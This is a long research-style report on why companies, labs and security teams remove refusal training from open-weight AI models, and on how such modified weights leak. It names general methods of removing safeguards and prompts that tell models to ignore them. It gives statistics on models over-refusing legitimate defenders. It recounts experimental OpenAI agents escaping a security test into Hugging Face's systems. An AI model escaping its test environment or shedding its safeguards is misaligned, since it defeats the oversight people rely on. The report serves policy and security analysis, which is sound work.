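# Legitimate organizations that strip safeguards from local AI models, and where those models go next

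## Open weights, refusals and what removing them means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Most developers train such models to decline certain requests, such as a request for help building a bomb. This behavior is called refusal. Companies, researchers and security teams sometimes change the weights so that a model stops refusing. Many of them have lawful reasons. For example, a security firm may want help testing a client's network, and a laboratory may want to know how dangerous a model could become if misused. The modified model, commonly called an "uncensored model", is a computer file that its maker can keep on one machine, give to a client or publish. Anyone who has a copy can run it without asking permission.

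### What a download hands over

A language model turns a user's words into numbers, runs them through a long chain of calculations and produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time. The weights are the fixed numbers used in those calculations. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the NPR journalist Huo Jingnan, likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The larger has 116.8 billion weights in a file of about 65 gigabytes. The smaller has 20.9 billion and would fit on a cheap memory stick.

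People often loosely call such models "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, points out that most developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. It describes a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models whose weights, data and code are all freely available. Safeguards become much easier to remove once outsiders can obtain the weights.

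ChatGPT runs on the company's computers, and its users never touch the weights. The company can therefore screen questions and answers with separate filters, search its records for patterns of abuse, close an account, ask customers who they are, or replace the model overnight. None of these controls apply to a person running a downloaded model. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls them trivial for users to disable. A downloaded model does keep its refusal training, though *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says this is often easy to reverse.

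OpenAI called its document on gpt-oss a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around gpt-oss and decide how to keep them safe. In some cases, businesses that wanted the protections of OpenAI's own products would have to add them themselves.

The lack of a company in the middle also attracts many users. AISI notes that an organization using an open-weight model can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to a particular task and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

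### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model works through trillions of words of text and learns to predict what comes next. Casper and colleagues note that it acquires most of its core knowledge there. In post-training, developers give the model example conversations to imitate, then reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. The model learns to refuse at this stage, because some of the examples pair a dangerous request with a polite refusal.

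A model can learn to refuse from relatively few examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5 percent of the training examples, which was often enough to produce safe answers to about 95 percent of harmful prompts. This kind of training treats refusals like any other answer. For every example, whether the answer is a recipe or a refusal, it adjusts the weights to make each next word of the answer more probable, given the words before it. The model learns refusing as one more pattern of text to produce in a certain kind of situation.

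The knowledge underneath mostly stays where it was. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, separates a model's capability, which sets the outer limit of the help it could give, from its disposition, which governs the help it does give. The article describes a pilot study in which the organization Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models and varied the stated reason for asking. The models complied with 17 percent of requests when the asker declared a harmful purpose and with 42 percent when the asker claimed to be a researcher. The technical content was the same both times, so a gap in knowledge cannot explain the difference. (Compliance is not accuracy, though, and a willing answer can still be wrong.)

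Safety training is thin partly because it mainly changes the first few words of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way.

Different training might do better, and Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested how much better in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They took three small models that had not yet learned to refuse and trained each in three ways: on example answers, on example answers with written reasoning, and on pairs of better and worse answers. They hoped for refusals that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce the model's general ability and responded to small corrections. No method achieved all three. The researchers did their own training on models with eight or nine billion weights, so the result is stronger evidence about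 the methods than about any commercial product.

Models also differ in how much they refuse before anybody removes their safeguards, so there is less to remove from some than from others. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. As released, the model will help develop exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws), and it blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.

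Removing refusals does not add knowledge either. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, then trained internal versions of the larger model for harmful work in biology and hacking. It concluded that even these versions stayed below the level of danger it calls "High". That finding covers one model from August 2025. By mid-2026, according to AISI, the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on hacking tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The capabilities of modified models are rising with those of the models people start from.

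### Removing refusals

Safeguard removal is any change to a model's weights made to stop it from refusing requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of who makes and copies models altered this way, describes three families of methods. Retraining continues the model's training on material chosen to make it comply. Direct weight editing, or abliteration (from "ablation" and "obliteration"), suppresses the model's internal signal for refusing without retraining. Merging blends the weights of a modified model with those of another, often to improve a skill such as reasoning.

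Removing safeguards differs from jailbreaking, which uses a cleverly worded prompt to get an intact model to answer. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, and a company that runs the model can train against the trick once it learns of it. Safeguard removal permanently changes the model file, and every later copy includes the change. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that some stripped models perform measurably worse than the originals, so removing safeguards can make a model less capable as well as less likely to refuse.

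Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that retraining a model on ordinary, harmless data can erode them. The warning has some credibility because Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, wrote the framework with the safety organization Concordia AI. A company that retrains a model on its customer-service records and then publishes it might weaken the model's refusals without knowing. This is not safeguard removal, which requires intent, but people who download the model may not notice much difference from one whose safeguards were removed deliberately.

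### What "uncensored" can mean

The label "uncensored" covers quite different modifications to a model. Most often it means that someone has removed the model's refusals of harmful requests, such as requests for help with weapons, malware or fraud.

Removing political censorship is a separate aim. Some models, notably from Chinese developers, who work under domestic content rules, either refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or give the official line on it. A company can retrain such a model to answer factually about the massacre while trying to preserve its refusals of requests about explosives. Retraining easily erodes refusals, so the model has to be tested to see whether it still refuses those requests.

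Models can also refuse requests that only look harmful. If a programmer asks how to "kill" a running program, meaning close it, a badly tuned model may decline because of the verb. Safety training can make this much worse. When Nguyen and colleagues tested a Llama model on 250 harmless but alarming-looking prompts, the share it mistakenly refused rose from 6 percent before safety training to between 34 and 60 percent after it, depending on the method.

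Developers can lower that figure while still training models to refuse harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models trained on the reasons for refusing, instead of stock refusals, answered more harmless requests. *FalseReject* (2025) found that training with structured reasoning also made models more robust against jailbreaks. The gains varied by model in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. A Gemma model trained with written reasoning wrongly refused under 1 percent of the harmless prompts, and its compliance with a set of harmful prompts fell from 72 to 8 percent. The Llama model trained the same way wrongly refused 43 percent of the harmless prompts.

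This kind of repair works poorly when a request's harmfulness depends on who is asking. Hall reports that in the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs a leading site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyze some of the malicious code, and then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could have submitted the same code with the same question, so training a model to read requests more carefully would not have helped it tell the investigators from an attacker.

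The name on a download page doesn't reliably show which of these changes somebody made, or whether they made any. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for words that suggest such changes, and its automated classifier rejected about three in ten of the results as false positives.

### Copies, lineage and recall

Hugging Face and the Ollama registry are model hubs, sites that host models for download. Much of what people download from them is compressed by quantization, which rounds each weight to a coarser value that needs fewer bits. The larger gpt-oss model would take up about 234 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, a common format. OpenAI stored most of the two models' weights at 4.25 bits each, which lets the larger model run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and the smaller one on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, about what an ordinary laptop has.

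OpenAI did its own compressing. Modified models are usually compressed by redistributors, accounts that repackage or re-upload what others have made. 10a Labs found that most of these accounts did not remove the refusals themselves.

Suppose a security company modifies a model and uploads it. A hobbyist merges it with a model that writes good fiction, a redistributor compresses the merged version into several sizes, and a programmer builds one of those into a chat application. The chain of models from the original to the last descendant is called a lineage. The people involved need not have had any contact with each other. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many such stages, in several jurisdictions, and that this makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm.

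A developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when they wrote. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but the downloaded copies would still work. An organization that publishes a modified model cannot recall the copies either, and Tse and colleagues point out that one modification can reach many users.

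The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls deleting a model from a hub a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a determined person can look for a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

Sources disagree about how much a model's size limits its spread. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to stay concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes a great deal of computing power and expertise. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at 4.25 bits each, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes, far more than a home computer can run. *Guardrails Under Test* dismisses this as a logistics barrier that disappears once someone with enough servers offers a stripped model online to anyone with an account. The objection is right about use, since customers of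 such a service need no hardware of their own. But unlike a file on a private computer, a hosted service has an operator whom an authority could in principle find and shut down.

### Which makers count as legitimate

In this report, a legitimate organization is one that has a lawful purpose for removing refusals and is identifiable and accountable, so that a client, regulator or court knows whom to approach. A registered company that tests networks under contract qualifies, as does a university laboratory working under its own name. OpenAI qualified when it trained gpt-oss-120b for harmful tasks to find out how bad the results could get. An anonymous account does not qualify, even if its owner has good motives.

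The term "legitimate" does not imply that the work was wise or that the organization handled the weights carefully. It also describes only the maker. OpenAI kept its harmful versions to itself. If it had published them, its purpose in making them would have been just as lawful, but anyone could have downloaded them.

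## Why lawful organizations remove refusals

Lawful organizations usually remove refusals for a particular job, such as investigating an attack, testing a client's defenses, probing another AI system, writing harmful examples to train a content filter, or studying how safeguards work. Some only want to keep refusals from halting an automated process. A permanently modified model can do these jobs, but in many cases so can an unmodified open-weight model or vetted access, in which a provider relaxes a hosted model's refusals for customers it has checked. The choice matters because only permanent modification creates a new file that others can copy.

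### The Hugging Face investigation

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the keys and passwords that the company's services use, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026). The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

The company's staff had a log of more than 17,000 events. They wanted to work out what happened in what order, find out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Such work usually takes days, so they gave it to analysis programs that run on language models. They started with leading commercial models over the internet. The analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company said those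 safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

The disclosure did not name the models. Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Forlini's article about that account, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused "a large part of that work", which suggests they did some of it.

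Staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face does not report removing any safeguards from GLM-5.2. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) calls the model "unconstrained", but Hugging Face calls it only "open-weight". CAISI found that GLM-5.2, as released, will help develop exploits, which probably explains why the published model was enough without changes.

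Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model checked and ready to run on their own machines before an incident, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." Its co-founder Clement Delangue seemed less restrained on X, where he wrote that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). He may have meant models that never refuse, or models that anyone can obtain. Four days after the disclosure, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on Hugging Face's site, repeated the advice about running an open model. The advice may well be good, but Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in it because it hosts open models.

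Vetted access might have solved part of the problem. OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program after the incident. If Hugging Face had already had a similar arrangement with a provider, that provider's models might have done the analysis, but the log and its credentials would still have gone to an outside company. An investigator using OpenAI's service would have sent the evidence to the company whose models had broken in.

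### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help people defending a network. The researchers examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore had a legitimate purpose. They counted a response as a refusal if it declined outright, deflected the question or gave only generic advice.

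By that measure the models refused 12.2 percent of the requests. The rate was 43.8 percent for hardening systems (closing off weak points before an attacker finds them), 34.3 percent for analyzing malware and 18.9 percent for responding to incidents. The models refused no requests to analyze logs, which seems at odds with what happened at Hugging Face. The submitted text probably explains the difference. Campbell and colleagues note that the students' log requests shared little vocabulary with attacks, while Hugging Face was submitting thousands of actual attack commands.

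Models more often refused students who said they had permission. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, and 11.6 percent of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the first group, the rate fell to 13.7 percent. They suspect that models have learned to associate claims of permission with attackers, who often pose as security researchers. AsiaOne gives this some support, reporting that attackers in recent breaches persuaded models that they were doing defensive work. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot study does not contradict this, since it compared self-described researchers with people who declared a harmful purpose.

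A provider that checks customers outside the conversation avoids this problem, because access no longer depends on unverified claims made in the chat. That favors vetted access for security teams that can send their data to an outside provider.

All three models in the study date from 2024, so the gap between them is more informative than the percentages, which are a poor guide to models released in late 2026. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent. A team running Llama 3.3 unmodified could have expected help with about fourteen requests in fifteen, and could have reworded the rest.

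### Penetration testing and pipelines that halt

A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Much of this work looks like what safety training teaches models to decline. Security Boulevard's *What is an Uncensored Model and Why Do I Need It* argues that security professionals "need models that are considered harmful by everyone else" and lists penetration testing as the first use, but it gives no cases or figures.

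In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues set up five web applications with 118 known flaws and had AI models look for the flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in two or three of every five runs. The researchers also retrained an open model with 80 billion weights on examples of authorized attacks, and it completed tasks that GPT-5.4 had refused. They have an interest in these results because they built the specialized models they recommend.

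Their results do not show that penetration testers need a modified model. The researchers also had models follow a structured procedure of planning a test, carrying it out, looking at the response and deciding what to try next. GPT-5.4 kept halting, so they left it out of the complete runs. Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the same procedure, so a tester interrupted by GPT-5.4 could have switched to either one.

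Refusals were not the main obstacle. The leading commercial models found only 4 to 8 percent of the flaws using their own methods, but detection rose above 50 percent for each type of flaw under the structured procedure. Retraining can add both skill and willingness, so it is hard to tell which one helped. The comparison also leaves out the original open model, so it does not show whether that model would have refused anything.

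A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the task by hand, but an automated program may be unable to do either. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent responding to a break-in could report the task complete while leaving the system exposed. They did not test such an agent, but GPT-5.4 stopped midway through some runs, which makes the worry reasonable.

Bianco advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse. A team can then keep a second model for the tasks the first one refuses, or switch to a model that does not refuse at all. Adding a second model is the smaller change, since it can be a rival hosted model or an unmodified open-weight one, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same. Permanently modifying a model to stop unwanted refusals on one subject also weakens its refusals on many others.

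Outside security work, many refusals are mistakes. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarize toxicology reports, and the model refuses whenever a report describes a lethal dose. The hospital needs a model that recognizes medical records, and the natural fix is better refusal training, as in *FalseReject*.

### Testing AI systems and training filters

Companies often attack their own chatbots before release, a practice called red teaming. The testers need many hostile prompts, and a model that refuses to write them is of little use. *Red-team AI without provider-side refusals*, a sales page for a hosted modified model, claims that most language models refuse to write such prompts. Testers still use ordinary commercial models, though the claim may be true of the most extreme prompts. Promptfoo's *Getting started*, a guide to an AI-testing tool, explains that the tool generates attacks through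 OpenAI by default and lets users substitute their own model. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a managed testing service for large customers.

Some researchers train an attacker instead. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), one model learned to write prompts that draw out harmful answers while a second learned to resist them. The researchers mainly wanted the second model, but the attacker performed about as well as strong existing attack methods when given ten tries at each harmful behavior. This work does require changing a model's weights, because the attacker has to keep improving as its opponent does. A vetted account with a hosted model would not normally allow that.

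A modified model can also serve as a baseline for testing safeguards. In a worked example on DagsHub, a site that hosts machine-learning projects, a tester gives harmful requests to an ordinary model and a modified one. The ordinary model should decline most of them, and the modified model should comply with many or all. The difference shows how much the safeguards reduce compliance. This comparison requires a modified model, but the tester can delete it afterward.

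Makers of content filters say they also need examples of unacceptable text. A filter is a program that learns to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable from labeled examples of both. *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the home page of the same seller, offers to generate "the edge cases other LLMs refuse to write." This is a sales claim, and the page's sample order does little to support it. The order is for 10,000 customer-service conversations about refunds and billing, which an ordinary model would write without refusing.

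A filter maker could plausibly need a model that writes threats, because a threat filter has to be trained on examples and a new platform may have few real ones. But an established platform already has examples in its moderation records, and an open-weight model with weak refusals could write many of the rest. A filter maker would have a reason to modify a model only after those sources ran short.

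The seller also offers software that can refuse, rewrite or redact requests according to the customer's own rules. It is meant for businesses that want to decide what a model refuses, rather than remove refusals altogether.

None of this shows how many lawful organizations modify models. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals, and 10a Labs studied models on public hubs, so neither study would include a company that modified a model and didn't release it.

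### Research on safeguards and dangerous abilities

To measure how much harm a model could do, a developer has to test it without its refusals. Otherwise, a low score might only mean that the model refused. OpenAI trained its harmful versions of gpt-oss for this reason, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested in a similar way. OpenAI says it was running them with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", and without the filters it uses in its products, to estimate their maximum capabilities. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI's researchers had assigned about 1,200 agents to the test.

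A lawful organization with a sound research purpose had weakened the refusals of the models that broke in, while the investigators were struggling with refusals from their own models. OpenAI's response focused on containment, monitoring and access. The company also deactivated and encrypted the most capable of the models, an internal prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. Testing for dangerous abilities requires a model that does not refuse, but the laboratory can secure that model after the test.

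Interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside a model, need the weights to experiment on those calculations directly. For example, a researcher can check for the fragility that worried Nguyen and colleagues by disabling one component and seeing whether the model still refuses. Ordinary access to a hosted model does not allow this, and vetted access usually wouldn't either. But the researcher can make the change temporarily, while the model is running, without saving a modified version.

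### Whether the work requires local modification

Bianco argues that an organization should have the final say over what its AI will do, which he calls "operational sovereignty". He writes that defenders lose time whenever a hosted model refuses, while attackers lose none. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, similarly says in AsiaOne that restricting defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers still have capable models.

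Bianco also observes that attackers mostly don't need to strip a model's safeguards, because they can pick one that doesn't refuse them. Defenders could do the same, though he argues that most of them depend on hosted services and lack the expertise to run a powerful model themselves. This is a real difficulty, but it would equally prevent them from running a modified model.

Confidentiality is a good reason to keep a model in-house, but it is not by itself a reason to alter the weights. A penetration tester may have a map of a client's network, and Hugging Face held live credentials. Running an unmodified published model on the same machine would keep that information just as private.

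The argument against relying on outside approval is harder to answer. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that a provider could exclude people unfairly, and that strict rules could make a model unavailable in an emergency, as happened to Hugging Face. Even a willing provider may not be free to grant access. They note that the American government opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies use Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. They also worry that American and Chinese dominance of the industry leaves Europe and the Global South with little say over access.

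Happe and colleagues also take seriously the opposing concern that attackers can use an open-weight model without any provider watching. They suggest discussing proportionate limits on access to dangerous models and tools, at least until defenders are better prepared or reliable technical controls exist.

Providers could also make their refusals more selective. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that American companies should replace their uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation", which would make different model capabilities available to different customers. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes basing refusals on how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate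 users ask for such help and how technically complex the request is.

Those criteria would probably favor a request to analyze the log of a past attack, because defenders routinely need that help and the answer does little to help an attack that is already over. Hugging Face might then have gotten its analysis without proving who it was. Penetration testers would benefit less, since a working exploit is as useful to a criminal as to a tester.

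An organization that wants independence from providers can use an unmodified open-weight model without anyone's approval. It therefore has the strongest reason to remove refusals when the available open models refuse its task, or when it wants to study models that lack refusals. The first situation seems to arise in practice. The company behind *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* now sells access to a modified version of GLM-5.3, a later relative of the model that Hugging Face used unmodified, so it presumably expects customers to want answers that the original would decline.

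Researchers also want their own weights because others can repeat an experiment only if they can get the same model. Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's tests on a prototype it has not released. An unmodified published model is enough for most experiments. When the findings concern a modified model, a second team needs either the same file or the same original and a full account of the changes. The first team can send the file privately to colleagues who want to check the work, without publishing it.

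## How modified weights leave an organization

A research team that sends colleagues a modified model no longer controls every copy of it. Even if the team never sends the model to anyone, its organization can have copies in a dozen places, and any of those copies can leak.

### Where copies accumulate

Suppose a security company retrains an open-weight model to help its penetration testers. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights, in case the run crashes. Some later checkpoints may already have lost most of their refusals. The finished modification may be an adapter, a small file that holds only the changes and must be loaded with the original model. Engineers combine the two into a complete model and compress it for the testers' laptops. The nightly backup copies all of these files. If the company rented computers for the training, another set may be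 in cloud storage, and a contractor who helped may have kept a copy at home.

Deleting a model from the main server may leave most of its copies in place. A 2024 report by the research organization RAND on securing model weights lists 38 ways to steal them. One is to take an additional copy that the owner guards less carefully, which can work even if the organization has secured everything else.

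RAND focused on the most advanced commercial models, whose weights fill terabytes, and expected their size to make theft easier to notice or prevent. Many modified models are much smaller. The larger gpt-oss model would fit in an ordinary phone's storage, and an adapter may take up a few hundred megabytes, about the size of a short video.

### Publication, deliberate or accidental

The simplest way for a modified model to leave an organization is for the organization to upload it. The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new models without guardrails on Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. Anyone can upload such a model, so these figures don't show how many came from companies.

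An organization can also publish files by mistake. In December 2025 an Nvidia employee uploaded the folder above the intended one to Hugging Face. Winkler reports in *Innovative and almost completely open-source* that a reader noticed, so Reddit users heard about the Nemotron 3 Nano model before Nvidia announced it. Nvidia published the model on December 15, so the mistake probably did little harm. A company that made the same mistake with a model it meant to keep private might not be able to undo the release.

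Storage outside the model hubs can also be left open. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company left documents about the model in an unsecured data store. Weights kept in a similar store would have been just as easy to reach.

### Exposed access tokens

An access token is a long password that a program uses to log in to a service. Programmers sometimes leave one in code they upload to GitHub, a site for sharing software, where strangers can read it. If the token opens a private repository on a model hub, a stranger can download the models inside.

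Wiz's *Exposure Report*, from November 2025, looked at 50 leading private AI companies and found that 65 percent had leaked working tokens or similar secrets on GitHub. One Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz found it in a deleted fork, a copy of a code project that outsiders could still recover after its owner deleted it. Small companies leaked secrets too, including one with no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub.

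Wiz sells security software, so it has an interest in alarming results. But another firm, Lasso Security, had found much the same problem in late 2023. According to SecurityWeek, Lasso identified 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens that gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Both firms measured what a thief could have accessed, which doesn't establish that anyone took a model.

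Some keys let a stranger use a model without downloading it. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left one on GitHub for two months. Anyone who found it could query at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, some apparently trained on SpaceX and Tesla data. The security company GitGuardian warned the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30. xAI could at least end that access by canceling the key.

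### Employees and partners

The two best-known leaks of model weights both happened after a developer shared a model with selected outsiders. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case. In March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through several torrents, which pass a file directly between users' computers. Someone also asked Meta's research group to add a torrent link to its GitHub page.

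The French company Mistral had a similar experience in January 2024. A user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People noticed that it performed unusually well and took prompts in the same format as Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. The customer had received a quantized (compressed) copy with a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a leaker. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", rather than demanding the model's removal. By then somebody had already converted the model back into an uncompressed format, and other users were expecting retrained versions.

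Most insider cases reported in 2025 and 2026 concern know-how or model use. In August 2025, xAI sued a former researcher, accusing him of stealing trade secrets about its Grok chatbot to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI also sued OpenAI, and that case narrowed to whether the researcher had disclosed training techniques. A judge dismissed it in June 2026, the law firm Beck Reed Riden reports.

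Techniques are harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organization can keep weights on a few secured servers, while know-how spreads through code, documents and conversations. An engineer who has learned to remove a model's refusals can do it again at the next job without taking any files.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. They reportedly kept using Mythos, though not for cyberattacks. The reports describe people using the model on Anthropic's systems, with no sign that they obtained its weights.

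### Intrusions

In May 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP offered to sell 450 stolen Mistral code repositories for about $25,000 and threatened to release them free if nobody bought them. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the repositories included code for training, retraining and delivering models. Mistral said its core systems and user data were unaffected. The reported contents were source code, so this was not a known leak of weights.

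An organization that keeps private models on a hub also depends on the hub's security. Holmes's *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism* describes a test in which Wiz researchers uploaded a model containing malicious code to Hugging Face. They used it to run commands on the company's servers and found that they could read and change customers' private models. OpenAI's test models later got into Hugging Face's systems, in July 2026, so the risk remains.

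### Models that anyone can reach

Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, normally accepts requests only from that computer, but the computer's owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. *Silent Brothers*, a 2026 study by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 computers exposed this way in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third were seen only once, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. A stranger who finds one can use it to generate spam or phishing messages with electricity the owner pays for.

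At least 201 of the machines ran standard "uncensored" prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safeguards. This number is a poor guide to how many exposed machines run modified models, because those models do not need such prompts. More machines may have used the prompts, since the researchers could see only those that the machines revealed.

An exposed machine normally lets outsiders use the model but not copy its weights. The owner can end that use by closing the connection, but someone has to be able to reach the owner, and SentinelLABS could not attribute nearly a fifth of the machines to an owner.

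A stranger who can only query an exposed model may still find a way to copy its abilities or reach its weights. RAND counts distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, among the ways to steal a model's abilities. That would be a lot of effort if an equivalent model is on a hub, but it could be worthwhile if the exposed model had rare skills. SentinelLABS warns that a stranger could ask a model connected to a company's files which access keys appear in them. One of those keys might open the storage where the weights are.

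### Why a leak might go unseen

None of these leaks is known to have involved a model whose refusals a company had removed, and no other public case of such a leak turned up. In the closest case, at OpenAI, test models with reduced refusals reached outside systems, according to ITPro, but there is no report that their weights leaked.

This is weak evidence that such leaks don't happen. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company that keeps no access logs may never learn that someone copied one. A company that does find out has little reason to announce it. The company whose token gave access to 1,000 private models did not let Wiz name it, and almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies never arrived or got no reply. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

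A leaked modified model would also be hard to recognize. People investigated Miqu because it was exceptionally good. If someone anonymously uploaded a security company's modified copy of a popular model, it would be one of the hundreds of modified copies that people upload every month, and users would have no reason to ask where it came from.

### What a leak adds

RAND leaves public models out of its analysis because securing particular copies of them no longer has any value. But a modified model differs from any public model it was based on, so the harm from a leak depends on how hard it would be for an outsider to produce an equivalent. That depends mainly on whether the base model is public and whether the organization added valuable training of its own.

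A company might download a public model, remove its refusals and change nothing else. If this takes few resources, a leak adds little, because an outsider could repeat the work or download somebody else's version. The leaked copy might still be better than the alternatives if the company took care to preserve the model's abilities. It would also save an outsider more effort if the base model were very large, like Kimi K3.

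A leak matters more if the company has also taught a public model something difficult. Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, is an example, although it was not refusal-stripped. Mistral had trained it from Meta's publicly available Llama 2, and on one test it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model. A security firm might similarly train a public model on years of its own successful break-ins. Whoever obtained that model would gain the firm's skill, which might matter more than the missing refusals. The model might also reveal details of clients' networks if it had memorized them, a danger that a security consultant raised with KrebsOnSecurity about the xAI models.

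When a modified version of a private model is stolen, the main loss is the model's underlying abilities, even if the developer's only change was to remove refusals. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model costs a fraction of a cent per answer. A thief who took the ordinary version could probably remove the refusals too, so stealing the stripped version saves only that step. But testers may keep the stripped version on research machines with looser security than the company's main product, which would make it easier to steal.

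The most damaging leak would be of a private model whose developer had removed its refusals and trained it for dangerous work. Outsiders would get a base model they could not otherwise obtain, along with skills that the base model lacked. A laboratory creates such a model when it trains one this way to measure the most harm the model could do.

The value of a leaked model can change over time. OpenAI made its harmful versions of gpt-oss while the base model was still private. Once the company published gpt-oss, a leak of those versions would have given outsiders only the extra training. A stolen private model also loses some of its advantage as public models improve. Based on AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail private ones in hacking, this could happen within a year, though a model with unusual training might stay ahead for longer.

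### Keeping custody of the weights

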